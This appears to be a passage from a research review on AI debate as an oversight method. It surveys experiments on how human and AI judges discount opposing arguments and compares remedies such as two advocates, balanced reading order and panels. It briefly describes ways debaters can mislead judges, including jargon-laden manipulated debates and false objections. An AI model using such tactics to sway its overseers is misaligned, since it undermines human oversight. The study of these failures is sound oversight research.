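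The judges' treatment of their own earlier answers supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 could see its first answer, but usually dropped it if it conflicted with the belief assigned in the system prompt. Counting true and false assigned beliefs together, it dropped 35 of the 43 answers that conflicted with the belief (81%) and 21 of the 353 that agreed with it (6%).

The prompt also left out how strongly the judge held the belief, so nobody can calculate whether a fair judge would have changed its verdict. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions conflicting and that the results may partly reflect how they resolved the conflict.

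The same models dropped wrong answers more often when they had no assigned belief. Together, the five models dropped 42 of their 115 wrong first answers (37%) and 41 of their 865 right ones (5%). GPT-5.2 dropped 13 of its 30 wrong answers, compared with 6 of 165 when it was assigned a false belief. The comparison is rough because a model's natural errors may be on questions where it is already unsure, and many of the 115 are the same question judged twice with the arguments in a different order. Still, most of GPT-5.2's resistance to correction seems to have come from the assigned belief.

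Even without an assignment, debate did not help every model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 5 of its 28 wrong answers and 17 of its 162 right ones. A bias towards its initial answers does not easily explain this decline, which came from abandoning right answers.

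A better way to instil a belief would avoid telling the model what to think about the question. The researchers tried one such method on three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played characters such as a physicist or a sceptic with a fear of flying, then kept its later activity close to the chosen character's. Used alone, the method barely worked on Llama and Qwen. When they were supposed to hold a false belief as judges, they chose the matching wrong answer only 34% and 37% of the time. Gemma chose it more often, but the method also damaged its correct knowledge.

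### How models treat their own first answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied answers that models had reached themselves. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Gemma then received a fictitious second model's answer and stated accuracy, and answered again. As in Hill's experiment with computer hints, the stated accuracy determines how much the advice should sway a fair judge.

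With a model, unlike with people, the researchers could also read initial confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, then hide its first answer before repeating the question. The model therefore had no memory of that answer when asked again.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence even when it received no advice. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, it usually changed a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not blindly copying.

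But the model gave contrary advice too much weight. When it could not see its first answer, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after contrary advice, and 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 56%, but a change 2.58 times as large would take it down to 27%. Hill's participants gave contrary hints too little weight, although Hill measured weights in log-odds, while Kumaran and colleagues compared changes in probability.

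When the first answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average about 9 points too high, but 30 points too low when that answer was hidden. The same model could therefore seem stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether the prompt repeats its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found similar tendencies in GPT-4o. The advice they gave was an answer without reasons, so models may respond differently to a full argument.

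### Judging a stronger system's answer

In oversight, the judge usually has to assess an answer that a stronger system prefers. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate on this task, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the stronger system and four models as judges. They selected the sessions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, happened to be assigned the answer that Gemini gave when asked directly. The judges therefore had no sign that Gemini had chosen its side.

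Gemini's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of other written questions and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges found Gemini's wrong answers about as convincing as its right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting the right ones.

Because the system was usually right, the small loss could outweigh the large gain. Open consultancy did give higher overall accuracy on the questions about hidden texts. But a developer who wants to avoid rewarding the system's mistakes might still prefer debate.

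Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either lowered their accuracy or made no clear difference. They suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning, which would mean they discounted both sides. They also suggest that models may be poor at judging debates because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

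Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in a format closer to critique. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five model pairings, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In all three, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as in open consultancy. Their scores came within three points of the critics' scores, so they were evidently making good use of the opposing argument. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

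With a critic, these judges mainly moved against their usual leaning. Two of them tended to approve too many solutions when they saw only the solution, and with a critic they mainly rejected more of the wrong ones. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject too many, and its largest change was to accept more of the right ones. These are averages, so a judge could still have kept its first impression on particular questions despite the critic.

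In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The researchers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share it had checked fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. Both judges tended to summarise what the critic had said without testing it.

Although this resembles ignoring the opposing side, a fair judge would have gained little by listening, because the critic in these two pairings was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better at this than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. But they tested only five pairings, and the two conditions always appeared together, so the results cannot show how much each one matters.

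### Can AI judges stand in for people?

Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate their COVID-19 judges by giving GPT-4o each participant's age, gender, education, type of home area, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, then having it judge the same claims. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time in debates where the debaters knew the judge's profile, and 77.3% where they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

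The persona judges' higher accuracy is good for oversight, but it means they failed to imitate people, because they avoided many mistakes that the real participants made. They agreed with the human verdicts in 66.1% of debates, while two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree in about 61%. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people in 67.9% of debates, compared with an expected rate of about 58%. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. These figures compare only final verdicts, so a persona judge could agree with a person after weighing the arguments quite differently.

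Models without personas are no more reliable as substitutes for people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one, people had moved towards their own party's position on oil drilling and immigration, but only after reading that the parties were deeply divided.

The models' average answers did not vary across conditions the way people's did. GPT-4o mini had the closest match in any experiment, a correlation of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, but in another experiment its correlation was −0.26. The models' ratings of argument strength matched people's moderately in one experiment and weakly in another. Many models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons.

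These models showed little party loyalty, which is unsurprising because they had no party affiliation. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which models with assigned political identities gave answers that looked like motivated reasoning. However, if a model is assigned an identity, it is again hard to tell whether it is biased or playing the role it was given.

The most direct comparison comes from Carro and colleagues, whose human and AI judges read debates from the same collection. Before debate, people with the true general belief were 42 points more accurate than those with the false one, and debate narrowed the gap to 26 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, debate widened the gap from 78 points to 85. People became more confident after reading a debate, while all five commercial models with assigned beliefs became less confident.

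Some small models had an even less human weakness, in that their accuracy depended on the order of the arguments. Llama, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 42% when it came second. Testing it only with the true side first would have made it look like a much better judge than it was.

AI judges are still useful for research. One model can judge the same question after reading neither argument, either one alone, or both, with no memory of the other sessions, so researchers can measure its values of *a* and *b* much more precisely than a person's. Those values matter if the model will be the judge in training, but they are a poor guide to designing protocols for people. If developers adjust a protocol to stop a model overreacting to criticism, they could make the protocol worse for human judges who already give criticism too little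 weight.

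## Which changes to a protocol make judges weigh both sides?

Protocol changes meant to stop judges from discounting the opposing argument act at different steps, from the first impression to the verdict. A change that stops judges from skipping the argument may not help those who read it but then ignore it when they decide. Many of these changes could also make judges more willing to give up right answers, not only wrong ones.

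### Two advocates instead of one

The idea that two opposing advocates protect a decision from bias comes from law. In American and English courts, opposing lawyers present the evidence, while in much of continental Europe the judge does most of the questioning. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) tested whether having opposing lawyers present the evidence counteracts a decision-maker's initial bias.

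*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes the experiment, in which college students judged whether a man who had used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They all heard 50 short factual statements, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 suggesting that it was not. In one version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out 25 statements. In the other, one person read out all 50 statements, still divided into two groups.

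According to Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in *Book Review*, the researchers led half the students to expect a guilty defendant by reading out a series of cases in which the same kind of action had mostly been unlawful. These biased students gave significantly more guilty verdicts when one person presented everything than when two people did. The number of presenters made no significant difference among the other students.

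Every student heard both sides, so the experiment tested who should deliver the arguments, not whether an opposing argument helps. The gap between the two versions was widest halfway through, when biased students had heard only the facts against the defendant. They had no defence case to discount yet, so having two advocates must have made them warier of the prosecution. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect an advocate to be one-sided and allow for it, but trust a lone presenter to be balanced. In the weighting model, allowing for one-sidedness would lower *a*, the weight on the congenial argument, without necessarily raising *b*, the weight on the opposing one.

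Damaska objects that the experiment had no established correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. He also points out that the students had to accept the statements as true, which made the procedure more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence. This makes the experiment weaker as a study of trials but more similar to AI debate.

Diamond and Zeisel think the researchers exaggerated the difference between the two legal systems, since European courts also have opposing lawyers and American judges sometimes ask questions. They also doubt that college students represent the wider public. They mention replications in France, Germany and England, but the international result they describe is about which procedure students preferred, not whether it reduced bias.

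In AI oversight, the best evidence for using two advocates is Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. Judges abandoned far fewer of their correct initial answers after a debate than after hearing only a consultant who disagreed with them. But the consultant argued only one side, unlike the lone presenter in the tavern case, who presented both. None of the oversight experiments above compares two opposing AI systems with a single system that presents both sides. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving all judges the same text and changing only whether it is labeled as the work of one system or two.

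Damaska also lists drawbacks of leaving the evidence to two opponents. They may leave out facts that neither wants to mention. A passive judge cannot ask the question that would settle the matter. This may be a small problem in AI debate, since Khan and colleagues found that letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. Finally, a skilled attack can make reliable testimony look doubtful, which is a serious risk if a debater earns rewards for false objections.

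*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on American lawyers, suggests that arguing for one side has another drawback, because it pulls the advocate's own view of the case towards that side. If this also happens to AI debaters, developers should not ask a system that has just argued for an answer how likely that answer is to be right.

### Asking judges to consider the opposite

People often rate an opposing argument harshly because they look for flaws in it and not in the argument they like. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that a more specific instruction works better than telling people to be fair.

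Their two experiments involved 150 people, one on new evidence about a social issue and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers got some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them material that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers explain that people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. A general appeal to fairness does not bring those possibilities to mind.

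A judge of the path-checking function could apply this strategy to each argument. When Alice says that a path can pass only if it begins with "/safedir", the judge would ask how that fact might make the function insecure. The judge might then find the problem with "/safedir-old" before Bob mentions it, and would have less reason to treat it as a quibble when he does.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested a similar strategy against anchoring with experts in a real-world setting. The experts were less influenced by a suggested figure when they listed arguments against it. The explanation is that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and listing counterarguments brings to mind some that does not.

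In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that each contributed separately to the final estimate. If that also holds for verdicts, considering the opposite would push a judge away from a right first impression about as strongly as from a wrong one. It would then make judges more cautious in general, much as a second explanation did in the fact-checking experiments.

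People can also write an opposing case and then ignore it. The students who wrote worst-case scenarios for their own assignments ignored them when predicting when they would finish. They wanted the optimistic outcome, whereas a judge usually has no such stake, so writing out the opposing case may work better for judges.

Experiments in AI oversight have tried related prompts but not this one. The AI-written research questions in Recchia and colleagues' study did not help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, and prompts that encouraged people to question an AI system's plan did not reliably help either. Those prompts asked people to examine the system's answer, which they can do while looking only for support. A better test would have judges write the best reason why their current answer might be wrong, immediately before they read the opposing side. It should include questions that judges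 first answer correctly, to measure how many correct answers the exercise leads them to abandon.

### Hiding the system's answer

If the judge's first impression comes from the AI system's answer, the protocol could withhold that answer until the judge has read both sides' arguments. This would act earlier than the other remedies, because a judge who doesn't yet favor a side has no opposing argument to discount.

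Damaska discusses a similar problem in continental courts, where the judge reads a file on the case before the trial because nobody can question witnesses usefully without knowing something about the case. The judge forms tentative theories from the file and may then be more receptive to testimony that fits them. Damaska acknowledges that much of this argument rests on intuition, even among experimental psychologists.

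Hiding the system's answer from the judge discards useful information if the system is usually right, but the protocol can add that information back after the judge has weighed both cases. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time, or 1.1 in log-odds, and its answer is "secure". Alice's case for "secure" has strength 1 and Bob's case against it has strength 2. A judge who sees the system's answer first and counts Bob's case at half strength ends at 1.1 + 1 − 1 = 1.1, or 75% for "secure". A judge who doesn't know the answer and weighs both cases fully ends at 1 − 2 = −1, or 27%. Adding 1.1 for the system's answer then gives 0.1, or 52%, the same result a fair judge would reach after seeing the answer at the start.

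This sum treats the system's record and its arguments as separate evidence, but a system that is usually right will probably also have better arguments for the answers it prefers. When developers use verdicts as training rewards, they may do better to leave the record out. Otherwise the system would be rewarded for an answer because it had usually been right before, even when its case was weak.

Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers before the chatbot's own answer, and Jain and colleagues showed people evidence without a verdict. The results are mildly encouraging, but a test of this remedy would need to give everyone the same two cases and vary only when they learned the system's answer, which neither study did.

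Judges may also guess which answer the AI prefers. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held, so judges might recognise the preferred side by its better arguments. In critique, the protocol cannot hide the system's answer because the critique is about that answer. The protocol could instead show two candidate answers, each with its own critique, without revealing which one the system chose.

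### Recording a first guess

Researchers can tell which argument was the opposing one only if they know which way the judge leaned, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the judge. Unlike the other remedies, asking doesn't help the judge weigh the arguments, and it may make the judge weigh them less fairly if people defend an answer because they have written it down.

Earlier results make this plausible. People have defended opinions they wrongly believed they had expressed, and Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often when it could see that answer. The Gemma experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a recorded answer, but a language model may respond to text in its prompt quite differently from a person who remembers making a choice.

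Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiments, all asked every judge for a verdict before the debate. Neither team included a group that gave no first verdict, so we can't tell whether asking made the judges more stubborn. If it did, judges in ordinary use, who aren't asked for a first verdict, would abandon both right and wrong answers more often than these experiments suggest.

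This is hard to test because researchers cannot identify the opposing side for judges who have not stated a leaning. The random computer hints suggested earlier would solve this by making each judge likely to lean in a known direction. Half the judges would then write down a first answer before seeing the arguments, and half would go straight to the arguments. If the argument against the hint moves the first group less than the second, writing down an answer makes judges give the opposing argument less weight.

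Researchers who only want to measure discounting could avoid the risk by asking a separate group of people who see only the question. If 70% of that group say that the function is secure, the researchers can treat "secure" as the likely leaning of judges who were never asked. Some judges will lean the other way, which would make any discounting look smaller than it is.

Outside research, recording judges' initial guesses might be worth the extra effort. A developer can send a question to more judges when the first ones start out very confident, or assemble panels whose members start on different sides.

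### Simultaneous openings and balanced order

Judges who start with no view may adopt the view of whichever debater they read first. To address this, researchers can have debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so that neither can shape their case around the other's, and can vary whose statement the judge reads first.

Khan and colleagues made two versions of their debates. Debater A defended the first answer in one version and the second answer in the other, and its argument appeared above Debater B's in every round. Carro and colleagues also had their debaters write simultaneously, and showed each of their 100 pairs of statements in both orders.

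Having both sides write at the same time removes the advantage of replying last, but the judge still reads one argument first. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, this reading order was enough to mislead small AI judges. When Gemma was assigned a true general belief, it was right 72% of the time if the argument for the truth came first and 20% if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% and 96% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference.

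The effect of speaking order varies in direction, so developers cannot correct for it by giving the first or last speaker a fixed handicap. Diamond and Zeisel report that whoever presented last in the tavern-brawl experiments had the greater influence, but the human judges of the AI-written detective debates tended to favour the first speaker.

Balancing the order prevents either position from having a consistent advantage, but it does not make any individual judge fairer. Gemma was right only 46% of the time, averaged over both orders. Balancing turns a predictable bias into scattered errors, which helps in training but not when somebody relies on a single verdict.

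An AI judge can read the same debate in both orders, and the developer can discard verdicts that disagree. This at least doubles the computation and can waste many debates. When Llama had no assigned belief, its accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the two orders, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 41% of debates. A person cannot read a debate afresh a second time, but the protocol could reverse the order of the debaters' statements from one round to the next. Carro and colleagues reversed the order of comments in this way when AI judges discussed a case among themselves, so that each judge's comments had the same average position.

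### Rating each argument before the verdict

Some judges may understand an opposing argument, think it strong and still leave it out of their verdict. Asking them to rate each argument before they give a verdict might prevent this, because a judge who has just rated Bob's objection as decisive would contradict that rating by approving the function.

The protocol could go further and calculate the verdict from the ratings. Suppose the judge who starts 60% sure that the function is secure rates Alice's case at strength 1 and Bob's at 2. The formula then gives 36% for "secure", whatever the judge would have said unprompted. But if the judge underrates Bob's case at strength 1, the formula gives 60% and the error remains. The method therefore helps only judges who rate arguments fairly but then fail to use those ratings. Experiments on political arguments suggest that biased ratings are common.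 In some of these experiments, people changed their opinions more fairly than their ratings would suggest, so a verdict calculated from ratings could be worse than one the judge gives directly.

One laboratory experiment supports asking judges to assess the arguments before giving a verdict. Jern and colleagues found that people reasoned better about two conflicting test results when they had to say which was more likely to be accurate. But the tests had known error rates, which real arguments lack. Kenton and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning before the verdict either lowered AI judges' accuracy or made no clear difference.

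A checklist of specific facts might be harder to bias than a rating of an argument's strength. Judges would check whether a path beginning "/safedir-old" passes the test, rather than rate how convincing Bob's objection is. They can check this directly, and if the path passes, the objection is hard to dismiss. However, someone has to write the questions, and an AI system that does so can steer judges by what it leaves out. A long list may also tempt tired judges to tick every box. None of the oversight experiments above compares judges who completed such a checklist with judges who did not.

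### Debates among several AI personas

A debate with more than two speakers might hold a judge's attention when one with two does not. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which GPT-4 plays several characters with different professions and backgrounds, who take turns discussing a question. Users can edit, replace or add characters, mark each argument with a thumbs up or down, and save arguments for later. The researchers compared it with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows passages for and against a proposal side by side.

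Forty university students and other young adults used both systems, four topics with each, in a laboratory. The topics included animal testing, universal basic income and whether to colonise space. Participants stated their opinion and confidence before and after each topic. An eye-tracker recorded how often and for how long they looked at each argument, and the researchers adjusted these figures for the length of the text. They then calculated the share of attention that went to arguments against the participant's initial opinion:

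share = (attention per opposing character) / (attention per opposing character + attention per agreeing character)

A share above 0.5 means participants looked more at the opposing side. The search engine had no characters, so the researchers compared the two columns instead.

The share of looking time was 0.545 with the search engine and 0.524 with the AI debate. Opinions moved slightly away from their starting points with both systems, and the difference between the systems was not significant. The debate therefore did not improve attention or openness to opposing arguments, compared with a plain list of points for and against.

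Participants' freedom to choose characters probably explains part of this. On average, they chose about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose more opposing characters changed their opinions more, but they may have been more open-minded from the start.

The measure of attention misses some of this avoidance because it is an average per character, so it does not fall when a participant removes an opposing character altogether. The researchers also excluded sessions in which participants looked at only one side because they had selected characters only from that side. Including those sessions would probably have made the AI debate look worse.

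Shi and colleagues report one benefit of the debate system. With the search engine, participants who scored higher on a confirmation bias questionnaire looked less at the opposing side, and the debate system seemed to weaken this link. The researchers call this a buffering effect, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.085 for looking time and 0.15 for the number of glances).

Even a clear increase in attention would not have settled the main question, because people sometimes read opposing arguments for longer in order to refute them. Most of the topics were also policy questions without an agreed right answer, so a change of opinion was not necessarily an improvement. For oversight, the most useful lesson is that who argues should be set by the protocol, because some judges will exclude the advocates they most need to hear if they are allowed to choose.

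### Panels of judges with different leanings

A panel combines judges who discount different sides, so that their discounting can cancel out even though each judge still does it. In the path-checking example, a discounting judge who first leaned 60% towards "secure" ends at log-odds of 0.41 for "secure" after reading both cases, while one who first leaned 60% towards "insecure" ends at −1.91. Their average is −0.75, or a 32% probability of "secure", so together they reject the insecure function.

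In general, if half the judges lean each way by the same amount, their average log-odds are:

average = ((*a* + *b*) / 2) × (strength of one side's case − strength of the other side's case)

The first impressions no longer affect the result, and both cases have equal weight. A balanced panel therefore behaves like one impartial but cautious judge, provided that it averages the judges' log-odds. A simple vote can lose this benefit. If two judges lean towards "secure" and one leans towards "insecure", the majority approves the function. A panel that averages would reject it, because the average log-odds are −0.36, or 41% for "secure".

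After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges from their experiments into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each panel would have decided by majority vote. They also calculated a version that gave more weight to more confident judges. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Confidence-weighted votes went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

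Those tests compare the panels before and after debate, so they don't show that voting improves on a single judge. Of the 324 people who gave verdicts immediately after a debate, including the panel members, 58.6% were right. If three judges are each right that often and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what Carro and colleagues found. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from debate, with voting adding a few points.

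The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is less certain. When the results are converted into counts, the majority vote was right in 45 of the 72 groups and the weighted vote in 47, a difference of only two groups. Weighting may still help, because confident people were more often right. In the single-judge and human discussion experiments, the 28% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

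#### Why voting cannot remove a shared error

Half of the 72 groups had a majority who held the false general belief about the subject. The results for the two kinds of group were very different:

| Majority's general belief | Majority vote, before and after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 24 → 30 of 36 right | 26 → 31 of 36 right |
| False | 7 → 15 of 36 right | 7 → 16 of 36 right |

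Debate helped both kinds of group, but those with a mistaken majority were still wrong more often than right. Voting makes the verdict that most judges lean toward more likely to win. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A panel of three is therefore better than one judge when *p* is 60% (it is right 65% of the time) and worse when *p* is 40% (35%). With *p* at 40%, a panel of nine would be right 27% of the time, and one of 101 only about 2%.

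If most judges still favour the wrong answer after the debate because of a common misconception, a larger panel makes that answer more likely to win. Weighting votes by confidence can make the right answer win only if some judges hold it and are more confident than the rest.

#### When judges discuss the case

Carro and colleagues found little sign that judges correct one another by talking. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave their verdicts, and then discussed the case for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, with six people switching from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence rose, though, from 66 to 71 out of 100.

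Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose by five points.

AI judges on panels tended to conform to the majority. The researchers formed the panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigning some a true belief and others a false one. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

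Requiring consensus also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Much of this drop could come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues marked panels wrong if they never agreed, which happened with about 4% of them. A developer could instead treat a split panel as a warning and send the question to somebody else.

In panels of seven that mixed five models and gave the judges different demographic profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4. Minority judges who had been assigned a false belief also corrected themselves more often in the mixed panels, 28% of the time compared with 9%.

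Diversity may not be the whole reason. Judges in the mixed panels were less likely to accept a false assigned belief, so 61% of their answers were right before the debate, compared with 51% in the uniform panels. When more judges are right initially, conforming to the majority will more often lead to the right answer. The researchers also changed the models and the demographic profiles together, and did not test voting in the mixed panels.

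Larger panels were not significantly more accurate. With simple voting, uniform panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. When most of the judges had a false belief, they were right 12% and 21% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence is riskier for these judges than for people, because the judges' confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted the assigned belief than on whether it was right.

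Using different models does not guarantee independent mistakes either. In one of the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used, five of six AI models sided with the right debater in the plain version, but all six sided with the opponent in a manipulated version where the opponent used professional-sounding jargon. This result is not typical, because the researchers selected manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model, but it shows that one trick can fool several models.

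A developer who wants a balanced panel needs to know which way each judge leans and find others who lean the opposite way. When nearly everyone shares a misconception, there may be few such people to recruit. Randomising which case each panel member reads first might vary the leanings judges form while reading, but it would not change the beliefs they bring with them. Panels also multiply the cost of every verdict, which limits their use in training.

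### Which remedies have evidence from AI oversight

In this table, "tested in AI oversight" means an experiment compared judges of AI debates or AI answers with and without the remedy, or compared different versions of it.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing advocates | Exposure to the opposing case, and trust in the congenial one | Tested in AI oversight |
| Considering the opposite | Rating of the opposing argument | Tested only elsewhere |
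| Hiding the system's answer until the judge has read both cases | Formation of the first impression | Untested |
| Recording a first guess | Measurement only, with a risk of commitment | Tested only elsewhere |
| Balanced reading order | Impressions that form during reading | Tested in AI oversight, mainly with AI judges |
| Rating each argument first | Use of the argument in the verdict | Tested only elsewhere |
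| Checklist of specific facts | Rating and use of the argument | Untested |
| Debates among AI personas | Attention to the opposing side | Tested only elsewhere, on questions of opinion |
| Panels with different leanings | Combination of the verdicts | Tested in AI oversight |
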